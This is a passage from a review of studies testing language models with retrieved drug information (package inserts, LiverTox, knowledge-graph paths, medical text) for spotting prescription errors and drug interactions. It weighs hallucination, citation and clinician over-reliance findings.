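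The specialists found no hallucinations in the 100 answers produced with retrieval. They counted a statement as a hallucination if it contradicted LiverTox, was absent from it or invented a link between a drug and a disease. This standard favours a model with LiverTox in its prompt, because a true statement from another source would count as a hallucination if LiverTox lacked it. For example, GPT-4o without retrieval lost credit for writing that long-term use of nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, could lead to cirrhosis. That may well be true, since lasting inflammation can scar the liver. The wrong grades for phenytoin and duloxetine are clearer errors.

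An answer without hallucinations could still be flawed. With retrieval, GPT-4o lost the most points for omissions, and the two Claude models lost the most for wordiness. Mistral 7B with retrieval was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o without it. The paper's examples of errors all come from GPT-4o without retrieval, so it is unclear what Mistral got wrong.

Rao and colleagues chose well-documented drugs and used the generic names that appear in LiverTox, so the right entry was available for every question. Brand names and newer drugs would be harder. Questions about interactions might be harder still, because the system would need to combine two entries. If someone asked about leflunomide with another drug that harms the liver, each entry might describe one drug's risk without mentioning the combination.

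### Pharmacists with retrieved package inserts

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with retrieval helps pharmacists find errors. They are not the team behind CBR-DDI. They ran Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a Shanghai hospital's own computers so that patient data stayed in the hospital.

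The program looks up each drug's package insert using the drug's code in the hospital's system, which avoids the risk of retrieving a similar passage about a different drug. It then adds the insert's text on uses, dosage, contraindications, interactions and precautions to the prompt. If it finds no insert for a drug, it alerts the pharmacist to check that drug by hand.

Two pharmacists with one or two years of experience reviewed 213 outpatient prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other had the model's comments. Senior pharmacists, who had not seen those results, judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

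| Reviewer | Missed, of 62 faulty prescriptions | False alarms, of 151 sound ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 28 | 9 |
| Model alone | 0 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with model | 1 | 5 |

Pharmacists using the model also took less than half as long, 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33. The 1.12 minutes excludes the 15 to 30 seconds of computing time, because the model had processed the prescriptions in advance.

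The model was good at raising possible problems, and the pharmacists dismissed 10 of its 15 false alarms. They accepted the other 5 and overruled one correct warning. In ordinary practice there would probably be more false alarms for each real error, because fewer prescriptions would be faulty than the 29% in this study. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 5% were faulty, about 35% of the model's warnings would be correct, compared with about 80% here.

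How much of the benefit came from retrieval is unclear, because the pharmacists never worked with the model without the package inserts. The effect of retrieval was measured only on the model's own output. Liu and colleagues ran the model on the same prescriptions with and without the inserts and counted hallucinations, meaning statements that contradicted the insert or established guidance:

| Subject of the hallucination | Without inserts | With inserts |
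|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 16 | 8 |
| Anything else (mainly doses and uses) | 26 | 2 |

The inserts removed nearly all the errors about other subjects but only half of those about interactions. Most of the remaining interaction errors were in prescriptions with more than two drugs, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model goes beyond the text when the inserts of several drugs overlap. The model can find a dose in one insert, but it may have to combine two to identify an interaction. The untrained models in ColdDDI had similar difficulty comparing two lists of enzymes.

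The 67 errors in the sample were also of only three kinds: 51 involved a drug that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, 11 an inappropriate dose and 5 duplicated treatment (some prescriptions had more than one error). The typical prescription had only two drugs, and no prescription contained a clinically significant interaction. The study is therefore good evidence that a model with package inserts can help junior pharmacists catch these errors, but it can't show whether the model would help them catch more interactions.

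### Hospital patients with many drugs

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, used much harder cases. They wrote 40 fictional patient histories based on errors that pharmacists in a Singapore hospital had reported. Each history typically had 13 medication orders, and together the histories contained 91 errors, including interactions. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

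Ong and colleagues first compared five models with and without retrieval from drug monographs and hospital guidelines. Retrieval improved every model except the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of the errors without retrieval and 49% with it. The researchers therefore gave the pharmacists Claude without retrieval.

Six pharmacists found 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with Claude's help. The difference among pharmacists alone, Claude alone and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the gain may be due to chance. Pharmacists with Claude found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times as many as pharmacists alone. But they did worse on inappropriate doses, finding 43% compared with 52% without Claude, and bad advice from the model may have misled them.

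False alarms were common with or without Claude. About 48% of the problems that pharmacists raised when working alone were not on the expert panel's list, compared with 43% when they had Claude's help and 65% for Claude alone.

Retrieval did not help Claude, perhaps partly because the system retrieved up to 50 passages, some of which may have been irrelevant. Ong and colleagues also suggest that models may not follow retrieved text that conflicts with their training. By contrast, the LiverTox and Shanghai systems searched only for text on the drug in question. But the tasks and models also differed, and stronger models gained less from retrieval in several of the graph experiments too.

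### What a patient adds to the question

These tests include facts that change the right answer but do not appear in K-Paths or ColdDDI, such as dose and kidney function. The kidneys remove many drugs from the body, so a standard dose may be too high for a patient whose kidneys work poorly. In the Singapore cases, 16 of the 40 patients had moderate to severe kidney disease. Retrieved text can include instructions for adjusting the dose, but the model also needs the patient's test results, which the Shanghai system did not have.

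The number of drugs matters as well. A patient who takes *n* drugs has

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

possible pairs. Two drugs form one pair, but 13 drugs form 78. A method that wrongly flags 5% of harmless pairs would raise about four false alarms for such a patient if none of the pairs interacted. A benchmark that presents one pair at a time does not show this burden.

Finally, a clinician needs to know how to manage an interaction. A "major interaction" may require stopping a drug, lowering its dose or ordering a blood test, and the best choice depends on why the patient takes the drug. The graph benchmarks do not score this advice, although Ordak and colleagues found that several models were weak at it.

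The clinical tests are small, with 20 to 250 cases per task, compared with 19,439 questions in the K-Paths test on DDInter. They also don't separate newly approved drugs from familiar ones, so a model that does well on them may be recalling well-known interactions that a pharmacist could find in an ordinary database.

### An interaction checker as the alternative

A conventional interaction checker looks up each pair of drugs in a database that experts maintain. It finds every pair the database lists and gives the same answer each time. Blotske and colleagues describe such software as performing perfectly on interactions in its own database. This is true almost by definition, since their answers came from Lexidrug, and it does not mean that the database is complete or its grades are right. Still, a hospital with a good checker does not need a language model to find a listed interaction.

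Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, compared ChatGPT-5 with UpToDate's interaction checker on 101 intensive-care patients in Turkey. They gave ChatGPT-5 each patient's drug list, with no retrieval, and asked only for interactions in category D (consider changing the therapy) or X (avoid the combination). It reported 726 interactions. The table shows how UpToDate's checker classified the same drug pairs.

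| Category in the checker | ChatGPT-5 warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| D or X | 80 | 11% |
| B or C (no action, or monitor) | 297 | 41% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that the checker classified as category D. If it missed no others, it found about three quarters of the serious interactions (80 of 105), while giving about six extra warnings per patient.

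Some of those extra warnings may be defensible. Ceylan and colleagues did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three blood-pressure drugs, among the checker's interactions, but they did not tell ChatGPT-5 to leave them out. A few warnings may also describe real interactions missing from the checker. A doctor would have to read all the extra warnings to find out which are defensible.

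The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8% reflects whether ChatGPT-5 and the checker agreed on D or X among patients who had a serious interaction, so it is not a detection rate. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. That analysis includes 84 of the 101 patients, but the median number of checker interactions per patient is zero, which would mean that at least half the patients had none.

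Models can also miss interactions. *6 Questions To Ask Before Integrating AI Into A Clinical Workflow* (MedCity News, 2025) mentions a comparison in which conventional tools identified 280 clinically relevant interactions and AI found only 80.

Drug-interaction checkers can find only the interactions their editors have entered, and they often ignore details such as the dose or the reason for a combination. Ignoring these details adds to the many warnings that clinicians mostly dismiss. A language model might help by sorting the checker's warnings according to the patient's dose, kidney function and other drugs. The checker would supply the interactions, so the model would not have to recall them.

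None of these studies tested a language model together with a conventional checker. Ong and colleagues left conventional checkers out of their comparison because the systems vary greatly between hospitals and pharmacists' familiarity with them could have affected the results. Most hospitals that consider a language model will already have a checker, so a more useful trial would compare pharmacists who have only the checker with pharmacists who have both.

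## Where medical retrieval goes wrong

Retrieved text improved answers about liver injury but did not improve Claude's answers on the Singapore hospital cases, and Ong and colleagues could only suggest reasons. Finding the cause requires checking the retrieved passages as well as the answers. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check both. Most of the passages were irrelevant, the models often cited the wrong ones, and the answers were no better than without retrieval. Two remedies helped weaker models but not the two strongest.

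A graph path would avoid some of these failures because it at least concerns the right drugs, but it can still be irrelevant, outdated or wrong. In a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine*, general chatbots outscored two specialized medical tools. The systems differ in much more than retrieval, so this result doesn't add to the evidence against retrieval.

### How the experts checked each stage

Kim and colleagues used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. Because each pair of answers has the same model and question, any difference between them is due to retrieval or random variation.

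For the answers with retrieval, a search program called MedCPT found the 16 passages closest in meaning to the question. It searched research abstracts, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines, a reference work for clinicians and Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues chose this set-up because it resembles the systems in many published studies.

The study used 1,924 "must-have statements" to judge relevance, about ten per question. Each is a single fact that a complete answer needs. The statements came from answers written by experts. For the exam questions, GPT-4o selected them from the experts' explanations, so one of the models being tested helped set the standard.

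The experts made 80,482 judgments. Agreement between them is on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance (Krippendorff's alpha).

| Stage | What the experts judged | Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Does this passage support this must-have statement? | 30,784 | 0.76 |
| Selection | Did this cited reference come from this passage? | 26,032 | 0.93 |
| Answer | Is this statement in the answer true? | 15,970 | 0.51 |
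| Answer | Does the answer include this must-have statement? | 7,696 | 0.74 |

The total is large because most judgments concern pairs, such as a statement and a passage. Comparing 1,924 statements with 16 passages each takes 30,784 judgments. The results still depend on only 200 questions. The experts agreed least about whether statements were true, so small differences in factuality should be treated with caution.

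These figures come from the version of 4 December 2026. Most barely differ from those in the first version, of November 2025, but the share of must-have statements that the passages supported rose from 33% to 41%. The two versions count almost the same number of judgments (80,502 in the first), so Kim and colleagues probably changed the calculation and not the labels.

The new version also tests the remedies on nine models instead of two, and on published clinical cases and real patient records. Its conclusions are more cautious. The first version recommended the two remedies as safer and more reliable, while the new one stresses that the value of retrieval depends on the model.

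### Most retrieved passages were irrelevant

Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16 for each question. The search did worse on exam questions:

| | Patient questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% |
| Must-have statements that a passage supported | 53.6% | 27.8% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the long case histories in exam questions interfere with the search. Retrieving more passages only partly helps. The top passage was irrelevant for 63% of patient questions and 82% of exam questions, so one passage is too few. But as the number of passages grew, coverage rose slowly and the share of relevant passages fell.

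A passage on the right topic counted as irrelevant unless it supported a fact that the answer needed. One example from the experts' training matched a passage about digoxin, a heart drug, with a statement about calcium channel blockers, a different class of heart drugs. Both concern the speed of electrical signals in the heart, but the correct label was "no support". A search by meaning can easily return such a passage by mistake because the two texts share much of their vocabulary.

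### Models often cited the wrong passages

The models were prompted to cite references, which could come from the 16 passages or elsewhere. The experts traced each reference to its source.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| References per answer | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References from outside the passages | 11.1% | 34.5% |

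Both models did better than random selection, which would pick a relevant passage only about 22% of the time. For 31% of questions, no passage was relevant, so the best response was to cite none. But the models also missed relevant passages when they had them, and Llama failed to cite nearly three quarters of them.

A model may write a sentence from memory and then cite the closest source, or use a passage without citing it, so a citation does not prove that the model used the passage. Masking tests this more directly by hiding part of the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. In ColdDDI, masking showed that some evidence in the prompt had little effect on the answer.

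Some of the references from outside the passages do not seem to exist. Kim and colleagues searched for a sample of them and could not find 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. If the sample is typical, about a quarter of all Llama's references may be invented, even though the prompt contained 16 real documents it could have cited.

### Retrieval did not improve the answers

The next table gives the change with retrieval, in percentage points. The last row covers the full set of 308 exam questions from which Kim and colleagues drew their 100.

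| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Must-have statements that the answer included | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | −0.6 | −3.6 |

Every change is negative, but most are small. In the largest, GPT-4o gave 124 error-free answers instead of 136. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 12 would be statistically significant only if no more than 36 of the 200 answers changed in either direction. Many answers might change by chance, because Kim and colleagues used settings that make a model's output vary between runs. These results are good evidence that ordinary retrieval did not help these two models, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

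Llama's loss of completeness is easier to explain. Kim and colleagues grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to the supporting passage, then compared how many appeared in the answers without and with retrieval:

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o without | GPT-4o with | Llama without | Llama with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
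| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search found no support for a fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without retrieval. Passages about something else seem to have led it to leave out facts it would otherwise have included.

The gain in the first row is less reliable because a model that includes a fact will often cite a passage for it, so the "cited" group partly selects facts that the answer got right. The last row does not have this problem, because the search happened before the model wrote its answer.

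Statements that cited irrelevant passages were also less often true. For Llama, 85.3% were true, compared with 94.0% of those that cited relevant ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.2% and 97.1%. Some of the difference may be because the search works worst on hard questions, where a model makes more mistakes anyway.

### A question about ibuprofen

One patient asked what single dose of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, is safest. The search found several studies that treated 400 mg as the standard single dose for adults. Some were bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a drug reach the blood in the same way. With passages from these studies in its prompt, GPT-4o answered that 400 mg was the safest dose.

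The passages were about the right drug, and GPT-4o copied the number correctly. But a dose smaller than the usual study dose is generally safer for a patient, and the right limit depends on factors such as kidney disease and past stomach ulcers. Kim and colleagues think the repeated figure of 400 mg probably caused the error, though they did not confirm this by removing those passages and asking again.

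GPT-4o made a similar mistake on a question about a blood test. Without retrieval, it correctly classified a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin as normal, but with retrieval it classified the level as abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, which did not apply to the patient.

Other errors began with the search matching the wrong subject. When a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

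### Filtering passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues tested a remedy for each of the first two stages. To remove irrelevant passages, they fine-tuned Llama 8B to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a passage supports the answer to a question. They trained it on the experts' labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs.

In cross-validation, which tests the filter on questions left out of training, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of all the relevant passages. Untrained models did worse overall. GPT-4o was more selective, but it discarded two thirds of the relevant passages. Expert labels therefore seem to matter, but they are expensive to produce.

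The other remedy is to have the model answer the question step by step, then use that explanation as the search query in place of the original question. This can remove distracting details from a long case history or add medical terms to a short question. On one exam set, the share of retrieved passages that the filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%. No expert checked these judgments, so the true gain is uncertain.

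If the model's first answer is wrong, rewriting may also lead the search to passages that support the mistake. For example, if the answer includes a false claim that two drugs interact through CYP3A4, the search would look for text about CYP3A4.

The first version gives these accuracy scores for Llama 8B with 16 passages:

| Exam set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
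| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |

Ordinary retrieval raised scores on two of these sets and lowered them on the other two, so the losses on the original 200 questions do not extend to every set. With both remedies, Llama scored higher than it did without retrieval on all four, though only slightly on MMLU-Pro. It also improved on a fifth, much harder set, MedXpertQA.

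GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three sets, where it already scored above 85%. These are its best results from six settings for the number of passages retrieved, so they may slightly overstate the gains.

Changing the search program made less difference. Kim and colleagues tried replacing MedCPT with either a traditional keyword search or a newer program built on a language model, and neither was consistently better.

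The new version confirms this pattern with nine models and 2,374 exam questions. Every model did better on average with the two remedies than with ordinary retrieval. But the gains over using no retrieval generally shrank as the models got stronger, as in several of the graph experiments, and the two strongest models did not gain at all.

The remedies may help more with diagnosis, at least for a small model. Llama 8B gained 5.0 points on 1,278 published clinical cases, and its first diagnosis was right 10.5 points more often on 2,019 real dermatology consultations. Clinicians reviewed 40 of the dermatology cases without knowing which system had produced each answer. They judged the top three diagnoses appropriate more often with the remedies, but Kim and colleagues describe the rate only as "numerically higher", which suggests that the difference was not statistically significant.

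### What a graph path would avoid

Using a knowledge-graph path would have prevented the poison ivy error. The graph search starts from a database entry, so once a program has matched a name to the right entry, the search cannot return facts about a comic-book character. Text systems can get much the same protection by searching only documents about the drug in question, as the LiverTox system did.

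A path in K-Paths also contains no trial doses or laboratory ranges, so a model could not have copied 400 mg from one or found the right dose there.

Invented references should also be easier to prevent. A program can print each link directly from the graph, with the database it came from, so the model does not have to write the citation. A text system could also print the passages it retrieved. With either system, the model can still add unsupported claims to its explanation.

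Missing evidence is a problem for both approaches. The text search found nothing relevant for 31% of questions, and K-Paths found no path between the drugs for about 29% of its DDInter questions. The K-Paths figure probably understates the problem because it doesn't include cases where the paths found were irrelevant.

Abdullahi and colleagues scored the answers but not the individual K-Paths paths, so it is unclear how many of the paths were relevant. In ColdDDI, annotators rejected about a fifth of the enzymes and transporters labelled as mediators, even though the drugs' roles had to be compatible. K-Paths does not require compatible roles, so a larger share of its paths may be irrelevant.

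The filter in K-Paths doesn't solve this, because it removes only repeated kinds of path. Researchers could adapt Kim and colleagues' approach by asking pharmacologists to label a few thousand paths and training a filter on the labels.

The model must still choose among the remaining paths, and it may choose badly. Up to ten sentences of evidence are easier to sort through than 16 passages, but they give the model less information about how strong the evidence is. A passage may show whether a claim comes from a single case report or a large trial, while a K-Paths sentence such as "Ritonavir binds CYP2C9" looks the same in either case.

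Retrieved information can also be out of date. Hetionet is a fixed release from the 2010s, so it lacks drugs approved since then. K-Paths sentences don't include a date, as research abstracts usually do, that would help a model or pharmacist recognize old information. BTE-RAG reduces the problem by querying live databases, but these still lack new findings until a curator enters them.

Links can also be wrong, or true of a drug class but not of every drug in it. DrugBank's category-wide interactions could produce the second kind of error. A text passage can contain the same error, but it may also mention exceptions, which a one-line link leaves out.

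Finally, paths might make a model fail to use information from its training, as the passages seem to have done with Llama. This may be why GPT-4o mini got some gene questions wrong only after BTE-RAG added facts to its prompt. The K-Paths tests could not detect omitted facts because they scored a single label for each question. A fuller test would require an explanation and check whether important facts disappear when the paths are added.

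### General chatbots against specialized medical tools

The comparison in *Nature Medicine* tested finished products. The general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The specialized tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher of the medical reference UpToDate. According to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, the general models did better in all three parts of the test.

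The first part was 500 MedQA exam questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives scores of 97.4% for Gemini (the best general model), 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. Gemini therefore answered 39 more questions correctly than OpenEvidence.

The second part used 500 items from HealthBench, which scores open-ended conversations about health:

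| System | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% |

OpenAI created both GPT-5.2 and HealthBench, which may partly explain GPT's lead over the other general models. It is a less convincing explanation for Gemini and Claude's lead over the specialized tools.

In the third part, 12 US clinicians rated answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked during their work, without knowing which system had written each answer. They preferred the general models' answers and rated the specialized tools about the same as the AI summaries in Google Search. CED Clinic notes that the doctors had originally put these questions to a general-purpose model. The doctors may therefore have asked questions they already expected such a model to handle well, and few that they would normally look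 up in a reference work.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* presents the results as a challenge to the value of specialized tools. A hospital deciding what to buy can fairly question that value, but the results do not show whether retrieval helps, because the companies do not disclose which language models their tools use or how they built the tools. The specialized tools may use weaker models than their competitors do, retrieve poor passages, or give shorter answers that lose points on HealthBench.

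OpenEvidence's MedQA score doesn't show whether retrieval helps or hurts. If its underlying model would score 85% alone, retrieval adds almost 5 points, though the product still scores below Gemini. If the model would score 93% alone, retrieval lowers the score by more than 3 points. To find out which is true, someone would have to test OpenEvidence with retrieval switched off or give its retrieved passages to GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues used this kind of same-model comparison.

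Their results suggest one reason why the general models could win without specialized retrieval. In their own test, the strongest models gained nothing from retrieval on exam questions, probably because they already knew most of the answers. This may not hold for drugs approved or doses changed after a model's training ended.

The comparison is also disputed, according to Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. UpToDate has responded to it. Other researchers cannot rerun the whole test because the full set of questions is not public. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use its product, yet there is little independent evidence on whether specialized or general models improve patients' health.

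## Whether answers stay the same and whether a path justifies trust

Most experiments so far score a single answer to each question. A pharmacist also needs to know whether the model would give the same answer again, and whether the evidence beside an answer is a good reason to believe it. There is little evidence on consistency. Experts judged predicted drug uses more accurately when they could see graph paths, but it's impossible to tell from the published results whether this came from better judgement or a greater willingness to agree. In a later study, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where the model was wrong and its citations seemed to support its answer.

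### Asking the same question three times

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, used the German national guideline on mouth cancer. They wrote 50 questions and put each one to six systems three times to assess consistency, but they do not report how often the three answers agreed.

Their statistics give only a rough upper limit on how much scores vary between repeats. Three surgeons scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Once each model's average is subtracted, differences between questions account for about 71% of the variation in scores, so differences between repeats account for at most 29%. The standard deviation between repeats is therefore no more than about 0.6 points. But answers with similar scores can still differ, because two different mistakes can both earn 2 points.

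Vollmer and colleagues then tested five models with and without retrieval from the guideline. They scored only one answer per question in each condition, so this comparison measures accuracy, not consistency. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the scores below by comparing each answer with the guideline's, without knowing which answers had used retrieval.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Hallucinations without | Hallucinations with |
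|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

On average, accuracy rose by 0.64 points, and the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. The accuracy gains for the two strongest models were not statistically significant, although GPT-5's gain on 25 further questions was.

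The test favours retrieval because the correct answers come from the same guideline that the search program supplies. The hallucination rates also depend heavily on who counts them. In the first round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, whereas Claude found them in 36% on the same questions. Vollmer and colleagues regard the two counts as not comparable. The surgeons' scoring was not blind either, because they could tell which answers had used retrieval 98.5% of the time, even after a program had removed the citations.

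Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes. Hallucinations still fell after an adjustment for length, so the shorter answers do not explain the decrease.

### Rewording the question and swapping the drugs

To test consistency, researchers would ask a model about each drug pair in several wordings and with the drugs in both orders. They would repeat the questions with no evidence, with definitions and with knowledge-graph paths, then compare how often the answer stayed the same under each condition.

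Whether paths make answers more consistent remains open, because none of the experiments covered so far compares consistency with and without paths. Abdullahi and colleagues ran the Llama models at a setting that should always give the same reply to the same prompt. Blotske and colleagues repeated their questions, but without retrieval. In ColdDDI, graph facts made answers more stable when researchers replaced drug names with synonyms, but those facts were listed separately for each drug, not as paths.

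Swapping the order of the two drugs could matter more for K-Paths than for a plain prompt, because it may change the evidence as well as the question. K-Paths keeps only the first path of each kind that its search reaches. If two drugs share two enzymes, the enzyme reached first may depend on which drug the search starts from, so the model could read about a different enzyme for the same pair of drugs. The published rule allows this, but how often it happens is unknown. Putting the two names in alphabetical order before the search would prevent it.

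### Experts who judged predictions with graph paths

The clearest test of graph paths with human experts predates K-Paths and does not use a language model. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) introduced TxGNN, a graph neural network for finding new uses for existing drugs. It ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved treatment. A second program, the Explainer, scores each link in the graph from 0 to 1 for its importance to the prediction, then displays paths of important links between the drug and the disease.

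Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each assessed 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. When they were shown paths, their accuracy rose by 46% (p = 0.044) and their confidence by 49% (p = 0.004), but they took longer over each prediction. Afterwards, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable, and 8 said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations.

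The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct. If the experts had accepted half the predictions at random when they saw no paths, they would have been right half the time. If the paths had then persuaded them to accept every prediction, they would have been right 75% of the time. That is a relative gain of 50%, slightly more than the reported 46% (if that figure is also relative), but the experts would have been no better at telling good predictions from bad.

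Nothing indicates that the experts behaved this way, and the extra time they took suggests they thought about the paths. But it would be more useful to know how often they rejected the four wrong predictions with and without paths. In the main text, Huang and colleagues report that paths raised confidence in correct predictions, but they give no matching result for the wrong ones. With only 12 participants and four wrong predictions, such a result would be imprecise anyway.

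Later work has produced more ways to display and check such paths. *molIEreVIS*, a 2026 paper on drug repurposing, describes two. DrugExplorer groups paths by type so that experts can compare them, and HypoChainer lets experts ask a language model about a prediction and bases the reply on links in the graph. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, also from 2026, compares a program's explanations with 464 mechanisms from DrugMechDB. That comparison tests whether an explanation matches what curators wrote, but it can't test whether a clinician who reads the explanation would reject a bad prediction.

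### Citations and wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did measure how physicians respond to wrong advice, though with passages of text in place of graph paths. They built CORA, a system that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gives them to a language model, which answers and cites the passages it used. In the study, 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. For every question, they:

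1. chose an answer on their own;
2. saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported the answer;
3. kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones. The next table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Case | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
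|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians accepted CORA's answers more often when the citations seemed to support them, whether the answers were right or wrong. This helped on balance because CORA was usually right, and physicians gained 93 correct answers in the supported cases and lost 15. Answers with supportive citations were also more likely to be right. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when at least two of them found a supportive citation, and 66% of the time otherwise.

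But physicians most need protection when the system is wrong, and they resisted wrong answers much less when a citation appeared to support them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be on the right topic without establishing the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference. The researchers had hidden the names of the guidelines and textbook, so the reputation of the source can't explain the result.

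The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the study did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's wrong answer plausible may have been more likely both to call the citation supportive and to switch. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none that reconsidered the question without CORA's help. It therefore can't show that the citations caused the gains or the losses.

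An experiment on skin images, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, did vary the kind of explanation. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), lay participants' accuracy fell by 14.6% when they saw a wrong diagnosis alone and by 21.1% when a language model also explained it. Primary care physicians resisted wrong explanations better. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

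*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), reports that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A pharmacist who opens a prescription and finds the model's answer already displayed is in the same position. The physicians in the CORA study answered first, so they may have resisted wrong advice better than they would in ordinary use.

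Explanations can also help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians diagnosed radiology cases more accurately when a model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation (by 7.2%, p = 0.04). They conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Physicians did 9.7% worse with a list of alternative diagnoses than with the step-by-step reasoning, so the form of an explanation seems to matter. Readers may notice a faulty step in a written argument that they would miss in a one-line citation.

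A K-Paths sentence is more like the citation than the argument. It always concerns the drugs in the question, so it will tend to look relevant, but it leaves out the steps between "both drugs bind this enzyme" and "the interaction is major". Its apparent relevance could make it persuasive even without those steps, although these experiments did not test graph paths.

### True paths, supporting paths and paths that produced the answer

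A path can be true, it can support the answer, and it can have produced the answer. These are separate properties, and each needs its own check:

| Property | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Every link is true | Look up each link in its original source |
| The path supports the answer | Ask whether the links, if true, make the answer more likely |
| The path produced the answer | Remove or change the path and see whether the answer changes |

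The path from ritonavir to leflunomide through CYP2C9 may be true, but it gives little support to the answer "major" because it omits what each drug does to the enzyme. The model changed its answer when it was given the retrieved paths, so together they probably produced the new answer. A weak path is arguably worse when it changes an answer than when it has no effect.

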